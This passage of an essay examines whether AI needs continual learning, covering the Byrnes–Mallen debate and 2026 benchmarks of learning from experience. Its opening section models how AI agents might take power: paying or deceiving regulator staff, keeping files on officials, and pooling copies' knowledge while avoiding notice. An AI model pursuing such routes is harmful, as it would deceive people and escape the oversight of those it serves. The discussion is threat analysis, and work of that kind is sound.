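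Nesov states this position more than he argues for it. He also starts with AI systems that already count as AGI, while Patel and Byrnes doubt that a system could reach that level without learning as people do. If Nesov is right that it could, his conclusion about takeover is quite plausible, because a system that could do nearly all intellectual work with frozen weights could presumably do the intellectual work involved in gaining power.

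One can also weaken the fourth premise without assuming AGI, because an AI with frozen weights could get local knowledge in several other ways.

An agent that can't learn on the job can still keep notes. Embassies face a similar problem, since diplomats move to another country every few years and take their experience with them. The new arrival reads the files and meets the contacts that the last diplomat recommended. Some knowledge is lost each time, but governments still exert influence abroad over decades. An agent that kept a file on each member of the regulator's board could work in much the same way. It would do worse where success depended on a feel for people that nobody had written down.

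A developer's next release can supply some of what an agent lacks. New models come out every few months, are trained on more recent material, and may be better at strategy and persuasion. An agent running on a new model would still need its notes to know about a particular chief engineer, but it could make better use of them. An AI might also pass on what it had learned more directly, by influencing the training of its successor.

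Human helpers already learn on the job. An agent that paid or deceived someone at the regulator would not need to work out who influenced the chief engineer, because its helper would know. The helper would also notice a change in procedure and might hear why the forged report had gone unanswered. But the agent would depend on someone who could make mistakes, change sides or go to the police. That may be acceptable while it is gaining power, but it is a serious weakness if its goal is to do without people afterwards.

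Finally, people might hand over power voluntarily. Mowshowitz, replying to Patel, argued that even models stuck at their mid-2025 level would transform the economy without continual learning. People would gradually build around what AI could do, instead of giving up when it didn't fit into a job designed for a human.

A regulator that did this might write down its unwritten procedures, move every decision into software and let agents handle routine applications. None of this would require anyone to deceive the chief engineer. After ten years, the regulator might have no staff who knew how to work without the agents, and humans would find it hard to take back control even if the agents had never learned anything on their own. The second premise would no longer apply, because the institution would have adapted to the AI.

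If Patel's argument about jobs is right, this is less likely, since people have little reason to hand important work to an agent that is poor at it. But they may accept worse work if it is much cheaper or faster. An army might let AI choose targets because its enemy's AI reacts in seconds, even if experienced officers would choose better.

### When copies share what they learn

Continual learning could also help an AI gain power in a way that no human can match. Patel argues that once models can learn on the job, companies will deploy copies throughout the economy, and the copies will be able to combine what they learn. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and it might soon become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its learning methods. This optimistic prediction has received less attention than Patel's criticism of current models.

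In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes one way this might work, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Specialised agents do jobs and send what they have learned to a central model, which periodically absorbs the lessons of many agents at once. Agents that keep notes could already do a simpler version of this by sharing files.

Pooled learning is relevant to the third premise because a thousand agents may together get plenty of feedback even if each one gets little. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

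Suppose an agent working with a regulator gets one informative outcome a week. If it needs 20 outcomes to learn how the regulator really makes decisions, it takes 20 weeks. If it learns less efficiently and needs 2,000, it takes 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. With 1,000 copies at work in identical settings, the less efficient learner gets its 2,000 outcomes in two weeks.

But no two regulators are identical. Let N be the number of outcomes the agent needs and c the number of copies. Let f be the value of an outcome from someone else's setting, as a fraction of the value of one from the agent's own. The time in weeks is then

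N / (1 + (c − 1)f)

With 1,000 copies, rounded up to whole weeks, the results are as follows.

| Value of an outcome from elsewhere | Agent that needs 20 outcomes | Agent that needs 2,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a local outcome (f = 1) | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| A tenth as much (f = 0.1) | 1 week | 20 weeks |
| A hundredth as much (f = 0.01) | 2 weeks | 182 weeks, or about 3.5 years |
| Nothing (f = 0) | 20 weeks | 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years |

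Copies can make up for poor sample efficiency if the settings they learn in are reasonably similar. When an outcome from elsewhere is a tenth as informative as a local one, the inefficient agent with 1,000 copies learns about as fast as the efficient agent on its own, but if outcomes from elsewhere are uninformative, the copies do not help. A tax office in one country may resemble a tax office in another quite closely, but there is only one Chinese Politburo, so an AI's copies could not gain experience in others like it.

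The formula assumes that the copies can learn in parallel, but some things have to be learned in order. For example, an agent may need to see how people respond to one approach before it can try a second. The formula also assumes that the regulator stays the same. If the regulator changed its procedures every six months, the agent that needed 20 weeks would have about six weeks to use what it had learned, and the agent that needed 2,000 weeks would never catch up. If a thousand copies all tried something suspicious, people would also have a thousand chances to notice and change the rules.

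Agents that do ordinary work might avoid this last problem. Suppose a thousand regulators use copies of one model to draft letters and check applications. The copies get regular feedback without alarming anyone, because learning how the office works is part of the job. If the copies pooled this knowledge and later used it to gain power, they would need far fewer risky experiments. Contracts and privacy laws might prevent the pooling, since a bank is unlikely to want its agents' experience to improve a model its competitors also use.

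Patel gives several reasons why the gain may still come gradually. He expects continual learning to develop like in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has kept improving since. A company will probably release a limited version first, and human-level learning may then take another five to ten years. Rivals will be able to study the limited version, work out how it was done and improve on it. Earlier advantages that were supposed to compound, such as having more users or generating more training data, did not let any one company gain a lasting lead over its competitors.

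He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. This adds a trade-off to the arithmetic above. Copies in similar settings learn one thing faster, but much of their experience overlaps, while copies in very different settings learn more that is new but can't help one another as much.

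Patel's reasons make it less likely that one company's AI suddenly leaves all others behind, but they are less reassuring about takeover in general. Over ten years, several competing models could become very good at running institutions, and people could come to depend on all of them. Gradual progress would give governments more time to respond, but only if they recognised what was happening and were willing to give up some of the benefits of using AI.

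### Which version of the claim survives

An AI could take power without updates to its weights if people hand power over, because the institutions adapt to the AI, or if human helpers supply the local knowledge. Continual learning would still help in these cases, often a great deal, by letting the AI do better work, rely less on its helpers and recover faster from mistakes.

The claim is much more plausible for an AI that tries to take control against determined opposition and then run the world without people. Such an AI could not count on anyone to explain how things work, and its opponents would keep changing the conditions it faced. It would have to run farms, power stations and chip factories for years and solve problems that nobody had met before. If notes and the context window cannot hold what it would need to learn, its weights, or those of a successor, would have to change.

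Whether a frozen model could master an entirely new field from its own notes depends on how language models work, and these writers' arguments about takeover don't settle it. If it could, even this last route would be open without changes to the weights. Otherwise, an AI with frozen weights could still gain a great deal of power, but it would need people, or AI systems that can learn, to keep it.

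## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn new concepts from its context

An AI agent with frozen weights can keep notes on everyone in a finance ministry. It is less clear whether such an agent could master a subject missing from its training by reading about it and reasoning in writing. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that it could not, and Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, wrote a detailed reply.

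### Imitating a learner

In pre-training, language models learn to predict what people wrote. People go on learning all their lives, but Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to expect a model to pick up their way of learning by imitating them well enough.

Byrnes's example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games through reinforcement learning. Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict this program's moves in the game Breakout, from its first clumsy attempts through a million rounds of improvement, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing far better than anything in its training data.

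The deep Q network improved because its weights kept changing. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the one that the deep Q network was running, and run it, but training only finds the transformer that imitates the network most closely. In Byrnes's view, the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that changes him during that month.

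Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates, so future models might reproduce what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute. But he thinks the geniuses would develop entirely new sciences if they spent a hundred years sealed in a data centre, and he doesn't think models with frozen weights could do the same. He is not arguing that language models are stupid or that they could never become superintelligent. He also leaves open whether software that repeatedly retrained a model would work, though he doubts that a closed group of language models could teach itself new concepts this way.

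One participant in the discussion cited an experiment in which an agent seemed to surpass the learner it had imitated. Byrnes replied that the agent had probably also seen the learner's later, better games, and the participant agreed that he had misread the graph. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, then using the same strategy to beat it yourself in five minutes. You would have learned how to beat the boss without learning how to learn. A fairer test would cut off the training data while the learner was still improving, then check whether the agent went on to do better.

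Another participant reported a small success of this kind with a recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step. The network learned to imitate 50 steps of a method for choosing between slot machines, and it continued to learn until step 100. The method mostly involves keeping a tally of wins and losses, so the result shows that an imitator can learn a simple learning rule but gives little evidence about whether one can learn a science.

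### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes longer context windows as one possible way to approach continual learning, and reports that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. Byrnes thinks longer windows help models keep track of information but not build new knowledge.

Byrnes asks people to imagine a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, nor anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail. Linear algebra consists of many interrelated ideas, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, and most sentences in a textbook connect one unfamiliar idea to another.

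A person who had never studied the subject would also find the books unintelligible at first, but after some weeks she would begin to understand them and her notes would make sense to her, because her brain would have changed. Byrnes argues that if she could send the notes back in time to herself before she started, they wouldn't help much, and her past self would still need weeks of study. He thinks a model with fixed weights is always in the position of the past self.

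### One pass through the layers

Byrnes's reasoning depends on how a transformer works. A transformer processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed about the current token and earlier ones, but information never moves from a higher layer to a lower one. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, and the next pass starts again at the lowest layer.

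A model that wasn't trained on linear algebra must work out the subject's concepts from a textbook in its context during the forward pass, whereas a model that was trained on it already has them in its weights. The untrained model can process several sentences in parallel, but it can't get far with eigenvectors until it has worked out matrix multiplication, which requires first working out what a matrix is.

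Suppose that each new concept takes m layers to work out once the model has the concepts beneath it. A chain of D concepts then needs

m × D layers

A model with 60 layers that needed five for each concept could handle a chain of 60 ÷ 5 = 12 concepts, with no layers left to answer the question. These figures are invented, and the number of layers needed would vary between concepts, but they show why a longer textbook might not help, since it adds text but no layers.

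Mallen accepts this limit for a single pass. But a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, and each token it produces is fed back into the first layer, so early layers can use results from late ones. Over T tokens, a model with L layers can carry out up to T × L sequential steps. A thousand tokens of reasoning would therefore give the 60-layer model up to 60,000 steps.

Mallen also notes that the software stores activations from earlier tokens so that later passes can look them up. He thinks that, for the next pass, updating these activations is little different in principle from updating the weights. If the model wrote a good explanation of a matrix, the activations stored at the final full stop might hold a rich representation of the idea, which later passes could use without recomputing it.

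Mallen thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to do this well. The model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, such as analogies with things it already knows. It might also learn to write several explanations of the same idea, notice when one hasn't helped, and try another. He concedes that current models are bad at this, that pre-training may not produce the ability, and that reinforcement learning is inefficient. A contributor to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* adds that developers lack open-ended practice environments in which a model can't earn its reward by cheating.

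Byrnes replies that written reasoning only adds text to the context window, like an extra chapter in a textbook. The textbooks presumably already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation. If the model couldn't understand this in a textbook, it won't understand it in its own notes, because the next forward pass has the same weights and number of layers. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. He grants that a model could in principle emulate any computer program step by step in its context window, but he doesn't consider this realistic and says the model wouldn't understand the program.

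The stored activations have a similar weakness. Those from low layers have had little processing, and the richer ones from high layers are available only to high layers. Mallen agreed with a participant who pointed this out, but thought models might manage with the information that passes through the written tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, though an explanation can run to thousands of tokens.

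Byrnes is right that writing more does not automatically produce understanding, but he assumes that the model's notes are as hard to read as the textbook, and they could be easier. After working out how to multiply two small matrices, a model can write the procedure as a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, which it can follow in a later pass without knowing what a matrix is. Good notes can therefore shorten the chain of unfamiliar concepts. It is less clear that a model could do this for a whole field and still understand how the ideas fit together. Mallen himself became slightly less confident during the exchange that a suitable explanation would exist.

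### An experiment that could decide between them

Byrnes noted that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. Its simplest form would not settle the dispute, because Mallen also expects current models to fail.

A better version would compare four copies of a model that had never seen linear algebra. The first would have linear algebra textbooks in its context window and answer without written reasoning. The second would have the same textbooks and no limit on its reasoning. Researchers would use reinforcement learning to train the third to learn other unfamiliar fields from textbooks, then freeze its weights and give it the linear algebra textbooks. They would train the fourth on the linear algebra textbooks, to check that a model of this size can learn the subject. If the third copy could solve new problems and extend the theory, Byrnes would be wrong. If it failed while the fourth succeeded,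 and larger models and more training made no difference, Mallen's view would look much less plausible. Removing linear algebra from the training data would be difficult because physics, statistics and computer graphics all use it.

Smaller experiments come close to parts of this. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a model with 13 billion weights on English text from before 1931 (Willison 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Their announcement, also called *Introducing talkie*, reports a test in which models trained on such old text had to write programs in Python, first released in 1991, after a few examples were placed in the context window. In one success, the model was given a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. According to AI Beat (2026), the programs it got right were all either very short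 or small changes to the examples. This shows that a model with fixed weights can do something useful in a field absent from its training text. But letter ciphers and subtraction are much older than 1931, so the model did not need many new concepts at once.

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model of about 300 million weights without any real text. Small random programs generated its training data, and no program appeared twice. Each program amounted to a new artificial language, so the model had to work out the language from the text so far to predict what came next. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

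A byte, the unit in which this model reads text, has 256 possible values, so guessing costs log₂(256) = 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, the model's cost had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The best possible predictor for this kind of training weighs up every language ℓ that might have produced the text:

P(next byte | text) = Σ P(next byte | text, ℓ) × P(ℓ | text)

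As the text gets longer, the languages that explain it best count for more.

This is good evidence that frozen models can learn something substantial that was missing from their training data. It also supports Mallen's idea that the right training can teach a model to learn from its context, although the researchers used ordinary prediction rather than reinforcement learning. But predicting Wikipedia is much easier than understanding it, and the model still did worse than ordinary language models. Three quarters of its layers also carry a running state from token to token. Standard transformers lack this state, which may loosen the limit on depth.

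The formula also fits an objection Byrnes made in the discussion. A learner of this kind can do only as well as the possibilities it considers, and he believes that a truly new field lies far outside them. After seeing a million binary digits of π, the model predicted the next digit no better than a coin toss, although a short program can generate every digit.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether models could work out a missing concept without a textbook to explain it. They trained models of up to 124 million weights on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer, though the symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10. None of the models could then handle problems with zero, even after pre-training on English text. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, the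 pre-trained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Pre-training on language roughly halved the number of examples a model needed.

The result fits Byrnes's view that models are poor at inventing concepts and learn them through changes to their weights. But the models were tiny by current standards, did not write out any reasoning and were never given an explanation of zero, so the experiment did not test Mallen's proposal. The models did better when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, than when it was 0 or 9. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models can fill gaps between familiar digits but struggle to go beyond them.

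### When the world changes

Much learning on the job involves keeping up with changes and does not require a new science. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of doing this with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite the model's written instructions without changing its weights, and four retrain all the weights. The other two compress experience into small add-ons or temporary changes, and they did little to help the model learn new tasks.

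| What changed | Rewriting instructions | Retraining weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | One method improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | One method finished at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts, in monthly copies of Wikipedia | The largest gains on changed facts, but worse on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning averaged 1.6 points above the original model |
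| Company reports, from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Predictions for later years got worse | The best method reached about 62% on later years |
| A Gmail account, after the agent's own actions | A larger model, Qwen-32B, completed 46.5% of three-step tasks, up from 32.4% | Qwen3-8B completed 40%, up from zero |

Self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, did best on changing subjects and company reports. This limits how much each round of training can change the model. The paper concludes that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of these settings, and that different kinds of change require different kinds of update.

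Some of the differences in the table are weaker than they look. In the first Wikipedia test, self-distillation also appeared to damage the model's memory of facts that had not changed. When the researchers removed cosmetic edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, both the damage and most of the learning disappeared. The share price test used only 50 reports from each year, so a model that guessed at random would often score several points above or below 50%. The two methods in the Gmail test are hard to compare because the retrained model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, while the larger model's written playbook came from earlier attempts at the tasks.

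None of the tests required the model to master a field of new concepts, and the researchers turned off the model's written reasoning, which is central to Mallen's argument. The results are therefore more useful for choosing between methods than for deciding whether Byrnes is right.

The paper does include a helpful measure of whether earlier learning makes later learning easier. Let R(i, k) be the model's accuracy on stage k after it has trained on the first i stages. Forward transfer is the average, over all stages after the first, of

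R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)

If a model scored 50% on the 2018 reports before any training and 54% after training on the reports up to 2017, its transfer to 2018 would be 4 percentage points. A model could lose no accuracy on earlier stages and still score zero on this measure.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen considers achieving this kind of benefit the main remaining problem. In his May 2026 essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting. Knowledge that a network seems to have lost often survives in its earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can recover it. Researchers have also worried that earlier training makes a network less able to learn later, but common training techniques considerably reduce this effect. Although models can often learn a task well from the context window, there is still no general method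 for applying what they learn to other work.

Lampinen thinks existing methods might be enough if developers combined them, so that a model wrote notes, looked them up when needed, and later trained on their contents. The main obstacles would then be the cost and difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for each user. Alternatively, AI may need a more basic change. Connections in the brain change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, with no sharp division like the one between a model's training and its sessions. Lampinen suspects that the division in models may prevent them from learning cumulatively.

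Unlike Byrnes, he does not argue that frozen models cannot have new ideas. He says continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, and that language models have recently appeared to reach new insights without it.

### New constructions in AI proofs

Byrnes's evidence from mathematics is much weaker now than it was in March, when he cited an apparent consensus among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's central construction entirely new.

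To complete a proof like this, a system has to define something unfamiliar and then use it correctly over many steps. It could hardly do so if each new token made its own definitions unintelligible to it. Such a proof would be direct evidence against the strongest form of Byrnes's claim, provided the system's weights stayed fixed while it worked.

However, a new construction does not necessarily involve new concepts. Byrnes gives the example of a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies. Nobody has pictured this before, but anyone can, because the parts are familiar. The proof may likewise combine ideas that complexity theorists had already published, though in a far more sophisticated way. Byrnes also objected that an earlier system relied on software to check its proofs, whereas people developed mathematics without such help. An AI trying to influence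 a ministry would have no similar way to check whether its ideas were right.

The proof makes it hard to argue that AI can't invent anything important, but it doesn't show how many layers of new concepts a frozen model can handle. Researchers could test this by giving the proof to models whose training ended before October 2026 and asking them to extend its construction to other problems.

### How much of an institution is new

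Most of what a newcomer needs to learn about an institution is new facts that fit familiar concepts. An agent might have to find out that the chief engineer at an electricity regulator relies on a retired colleague, but it already knows what an informal adviser is. The same is true of who owes whom a favour, which committee really decides, and how long a minister takes to answer letters. There may be thousands of these facts, but few depend on a long chain of unfamiliar ideas. Institutions also have to replace their staff, which they could not do if every recruit needed years to grasp their basic concepts.

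Some local knowledge builds up in layers. A bank's software may define one measure of risk in terms of three others, each with its own history and exceptions. Byrnes believes models are most likely to fail in private systems like this, where many parts interact and none of it is on the internet. But the bank's measures rest on public ideas such as loans, defaults and probability, so the chain of new concepts is probably much shorter than in linear algebra.

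Familiar concepts can also mislead a model. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) examines how models work out what a short list of words has in common. They appear to rely on familiar features, even when these don't help. Given four words that shared a spelling feature, the models still seemed to take the words' meanings into account. An agent might similarly take "approved" in its usual sense in an office where it only means someone has received the form.

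Training can reduce this problem. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes exercises that give a model the definition of a label, term or rule and a question it can answer only from that definition. After training on them, small models were better at following made-up or swapped labels but slightly worse at some tests of reasoning about relationships described in the text. An agent with this training might use the office's private vocabulary correctly and still misunderstand how its departments depend on one another.

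Mallen makes a similar point about AI research. He thinks AI could automate it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because existing fields supply most of the concepts. If that is true of research, it is probably even more true of tax offices and armies. The limit Byrnes describes would then be a greater obstacle for an AI that had to develop new sciences without people than for one trying to gain influence over existing institutions.

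That could change as the institutions change. The training data for a model trained in 2026 includes a lot about central banks run by people, but very little about a central bank where thousands of AI agents negotiate with each other. People may not yet have the concepts to describe such a bank.

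## Benchmarks of learning from experience

An agent in a tax office would mostly need to learn local details rather than a new science. In 2026, several research groups built benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, to measure how well agents with frozen weights learn such details as they work.

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether an agent learns from experience, because the agent starts each problem with no record of the earlier ones. If a new model scores 70% where an older one scored 60%, the new model is more capable, but the scores don't measure whether either would have improved by its fiftieth problem. Giving the agent the problems in a row and letting it keep notes doesn't help much, because benchmark developers usually choose unrelated problems on purpose, so little in the first problem is useful for the fiftieth. Some benchmarks test memory, but many of them only check whether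 an agent can answer questions about earlier conversations, which it could do perfectly without ever getting better at its work.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a task that can reveal learning. The agent must start well below the best possible score, the problems must share a hidden pattern that no model could know from its training, and the early problems must give the agent enough information to work out the pattern. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has six such tasks with 301 problems in total. Two or three specialists in the field reviewed each task for realism.

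| Task | Problems | What an agent can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Where the data are and how they are coded | Tables and columns change halfway |
| Fixing bugs in software | 19 | Where a project keeps its main code and how to run its tests | A second project replaces the first |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active |
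| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits of patients predict survival | Each new study has its own codes and biases |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales of each kind of product grow | The agent sees a different shop's records each year |

### Forty questions about one database

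The database contains Amazon product reviews in three categories, with deliberately unhelpful labels. Reviews of electronics are in a table named g2_reviews, where a column named vrf records whether the reviewer bought the product. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent has to discover all this by running queries, with a limit of 15 per question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

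1 − (queries used / 15)

One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows the table and the column needs one query, so it scores 1 − 1/15, or 0.93. An agent that doesn't know them might need three queries and would score 0.80.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column with new electronics prices but keep the old column. They also rename the table that describes musical instruments, remove some of its rows and put a new table in its place. An agent that trusts its old notes about electronics will get an outdated price and no error message. Offices have the same problem when a supplier changes banks and the old account stays open.

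### Separating learning from ability

Asawa and colleagues ran each system in two ways. In the stateful run, the system kept its history from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it started afresh each time. They then calculated

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

where the first two terms are the system's average scores in the two runs and the maximum is the best possible average. If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, its gain is

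(0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

The agent has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The same 0.15 rise from a starting score of 0.80 would give a gain of 0.75, because there would be less room to improve.

On the database task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 without its history and 0.551 with it. The gain of 0.346 was 43.6% of the possible improvement, and this was the best result on the task.

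The poker results show why the stateless run matters. Sonnet 4.6 won about 340 big blinds over 120 hands when it kept its whole history in the context window (a big blind is one of the game's forced opening bets). GPT-5.4 won only 96 the same way. But Sonnet 4.6 would have won about 317 if it had forgotten every hand, so most of its lead came from being better at poker. Only 23 big blinds came from learning about its opponents, a difference barely larger than its standard error of 20.

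A weakness of the gain formula is that its maximum may be unreachable. To score 1.0 on the database task, an agent would have to answer every question without running a query, but it usually needs at least one to find the answer. If the maximum were set at 0.933, the score for using one query per question, Claude Code's gain would be about 48%. The maximum for the software task is similarly unrealistic, since it requires the agent to fix every bug in one step. The published percentages therefore understate how much of the achievable improvement these agents made.

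### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and software. The simplest kept the whole conversation in the context window. They compared this with several dedicated memory systems. One gave the model a notepad to update as it worked. Another, Mem0, automatically extracted facts and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step. A third, ACE, revised a written playbook after every problem.

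Plain context with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average gain, at 25.4%. The table compares systems that used the same model.

| Model | Method | Average gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | $18 |
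| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. In this table it beats the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did just as well. Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind *Continual Learning Bench*, maintains a leaderboard with slightly different averages, where Mem0 leads plain context by 22.4% to 18.9%. The tasks were also fairly short, which favours plain context because it discards nothing until the window is full. An agent that worked in an office for months would have to condense its history or select from it.

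The evidence that saved experience can hurt performance is clearer than the ranking. With the notepad, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds at poker, about 200 fewer than it would have won without any record of earlier hands. Four other systems also did worse with their history than without it. An employee would also be misled by bad notes, but would probably stop using them after losing enough money.

In the database task, agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the furniture task, one agent made the opposite mistake and changed its forecast too readily. It decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its overall score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated sales and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five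 years. The drop in score was very weak evidence for this change, because the score covered 75 forecasts and only a few were for the bed frame.

Another failure was not recognising when old experience was relevant. In the disease task, one agent had already read studies with data on family history and memory tests. By the fifteenth study, which lacked those data, it had concluded that 28 of the 36 groups of patients didn't apply, and it gave all 28 the same survival estimates. The information was in its notes, so more storage would not have helped.

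In all three cases, the agent misjudged what its experience meant. This fits Ryan Greenblatt's view that models learn too little from each attempt.

### Scores since June

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. The newest model among them was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, although Snorkel AI's pages for ordinary benchmarks already had scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The 25.4% therefore applies to models from the first months of the year, and the leaderboard can't show whether later ones learn better. Newer models don't necessarily learn better. With plain context, Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the older Sonnet 4.6.

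The leaderboard had no human score either, though Snorkel AI was helping to measure human performance on some tasks. Without one, it is hard to say how bad 25.4% is. Dwarkesh Patel's argument about jobs depends on people learning much more than AI systems from the same experience, and this benchmark can't test that until people have done the tasks too.

### Five assignments in one job

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles, and each task is a ladder of five assignments. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose computer chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes affect the chips. It then tests a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, and prepares the result for a security review. Finally, it writes a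 notice for customers about faults in chips the team has already sold. The later assignments draw on the list of fixes from the first and the tests from the second.

An agent reaches the next level only if its work meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness in two separate runs, the first allowing one submission per level and the second allowing two. If an agent's first submission failed in the second run, the agent learned which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once.

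Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best. It passed 47.7% of levels with feedback and 42.2% without. With feedback, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Across all the combinations, the median improvement from feedback and a revision was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, by 13.2 points, and finished 23 ladders, up from eight.

These results show much less about learning than their name suggests, because the exam had no stateless run, in which the agent is reset before each task. Its developers acknowledge that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require one. The 5.3 points combine the value of feedback with the value of a second try, and an employee who gets a report back with one section marked can correct that section without getting any better at writing the next report.

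A simple calculation shows how little the headline scores reveal. Suppose an agent never learns anything and has the same chance q of passing any level it reaches. On average, it will pass this share of all levels:

(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) / 5

If q is 0.75, the agent passes 45.8% of levels and finishes 23.7% (0.75⁵) of the ladders. Opus 5 scored 47.7% and 23.3%. Its pass rate varied more between levels, from 86% of first levels to only 66% of the second levels it reached. Still, an agent that learned nothing could have achieved almost the same overall scores.

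The scores also don't show that Opus 5 failed to learn. The average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the last. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass 56% of 19-item checklists but only 32% of 37-item ones. Learning might therefore partly offset the added difficulty without raising the pass rate.

With feedback, the median combination's pass rate rose from 55% on the second levels it reached to 80% on the fifth. But an agent reached a fifth level only on ladders where it had already passed four levels, and these were probably the easiest ones for that agent. The developers mention both this explanation and the possibility that the agents benefited from experience.

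Many of the links between levels also consist of files. In 88 of the ladders, a later assignment or its checklist refers to a file from an earlier level. Building on last month's spreadsheet is normal in office work, but an agent can open a spreadsheet without having learned anything from making it.

The exam gives better evidence about harnesses. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that manage memory and tools differently. With feedback, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The models' weights were the same in both, so the 11.4-point gap came from the harness. That is about twice the difference feedback made for the median combination. Hermes-Agent may have kept more useful notes, or it may just have handled files and applications better.

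The exam results also allow a small comparison between model generations. In Hermes-Agent with feedback, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7%. Each model had only one run, and all three belong to one family of smaller models, but the results are another reason not to assume that every new release does better on this kind of work.

### One hundred tasks in a row

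*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) did include a run in which the agent started each task afresh. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks get harder, and the researchers ordered them so that the agent could practise skills on early tasks that it would need for later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write a new skill file or revise an old one.

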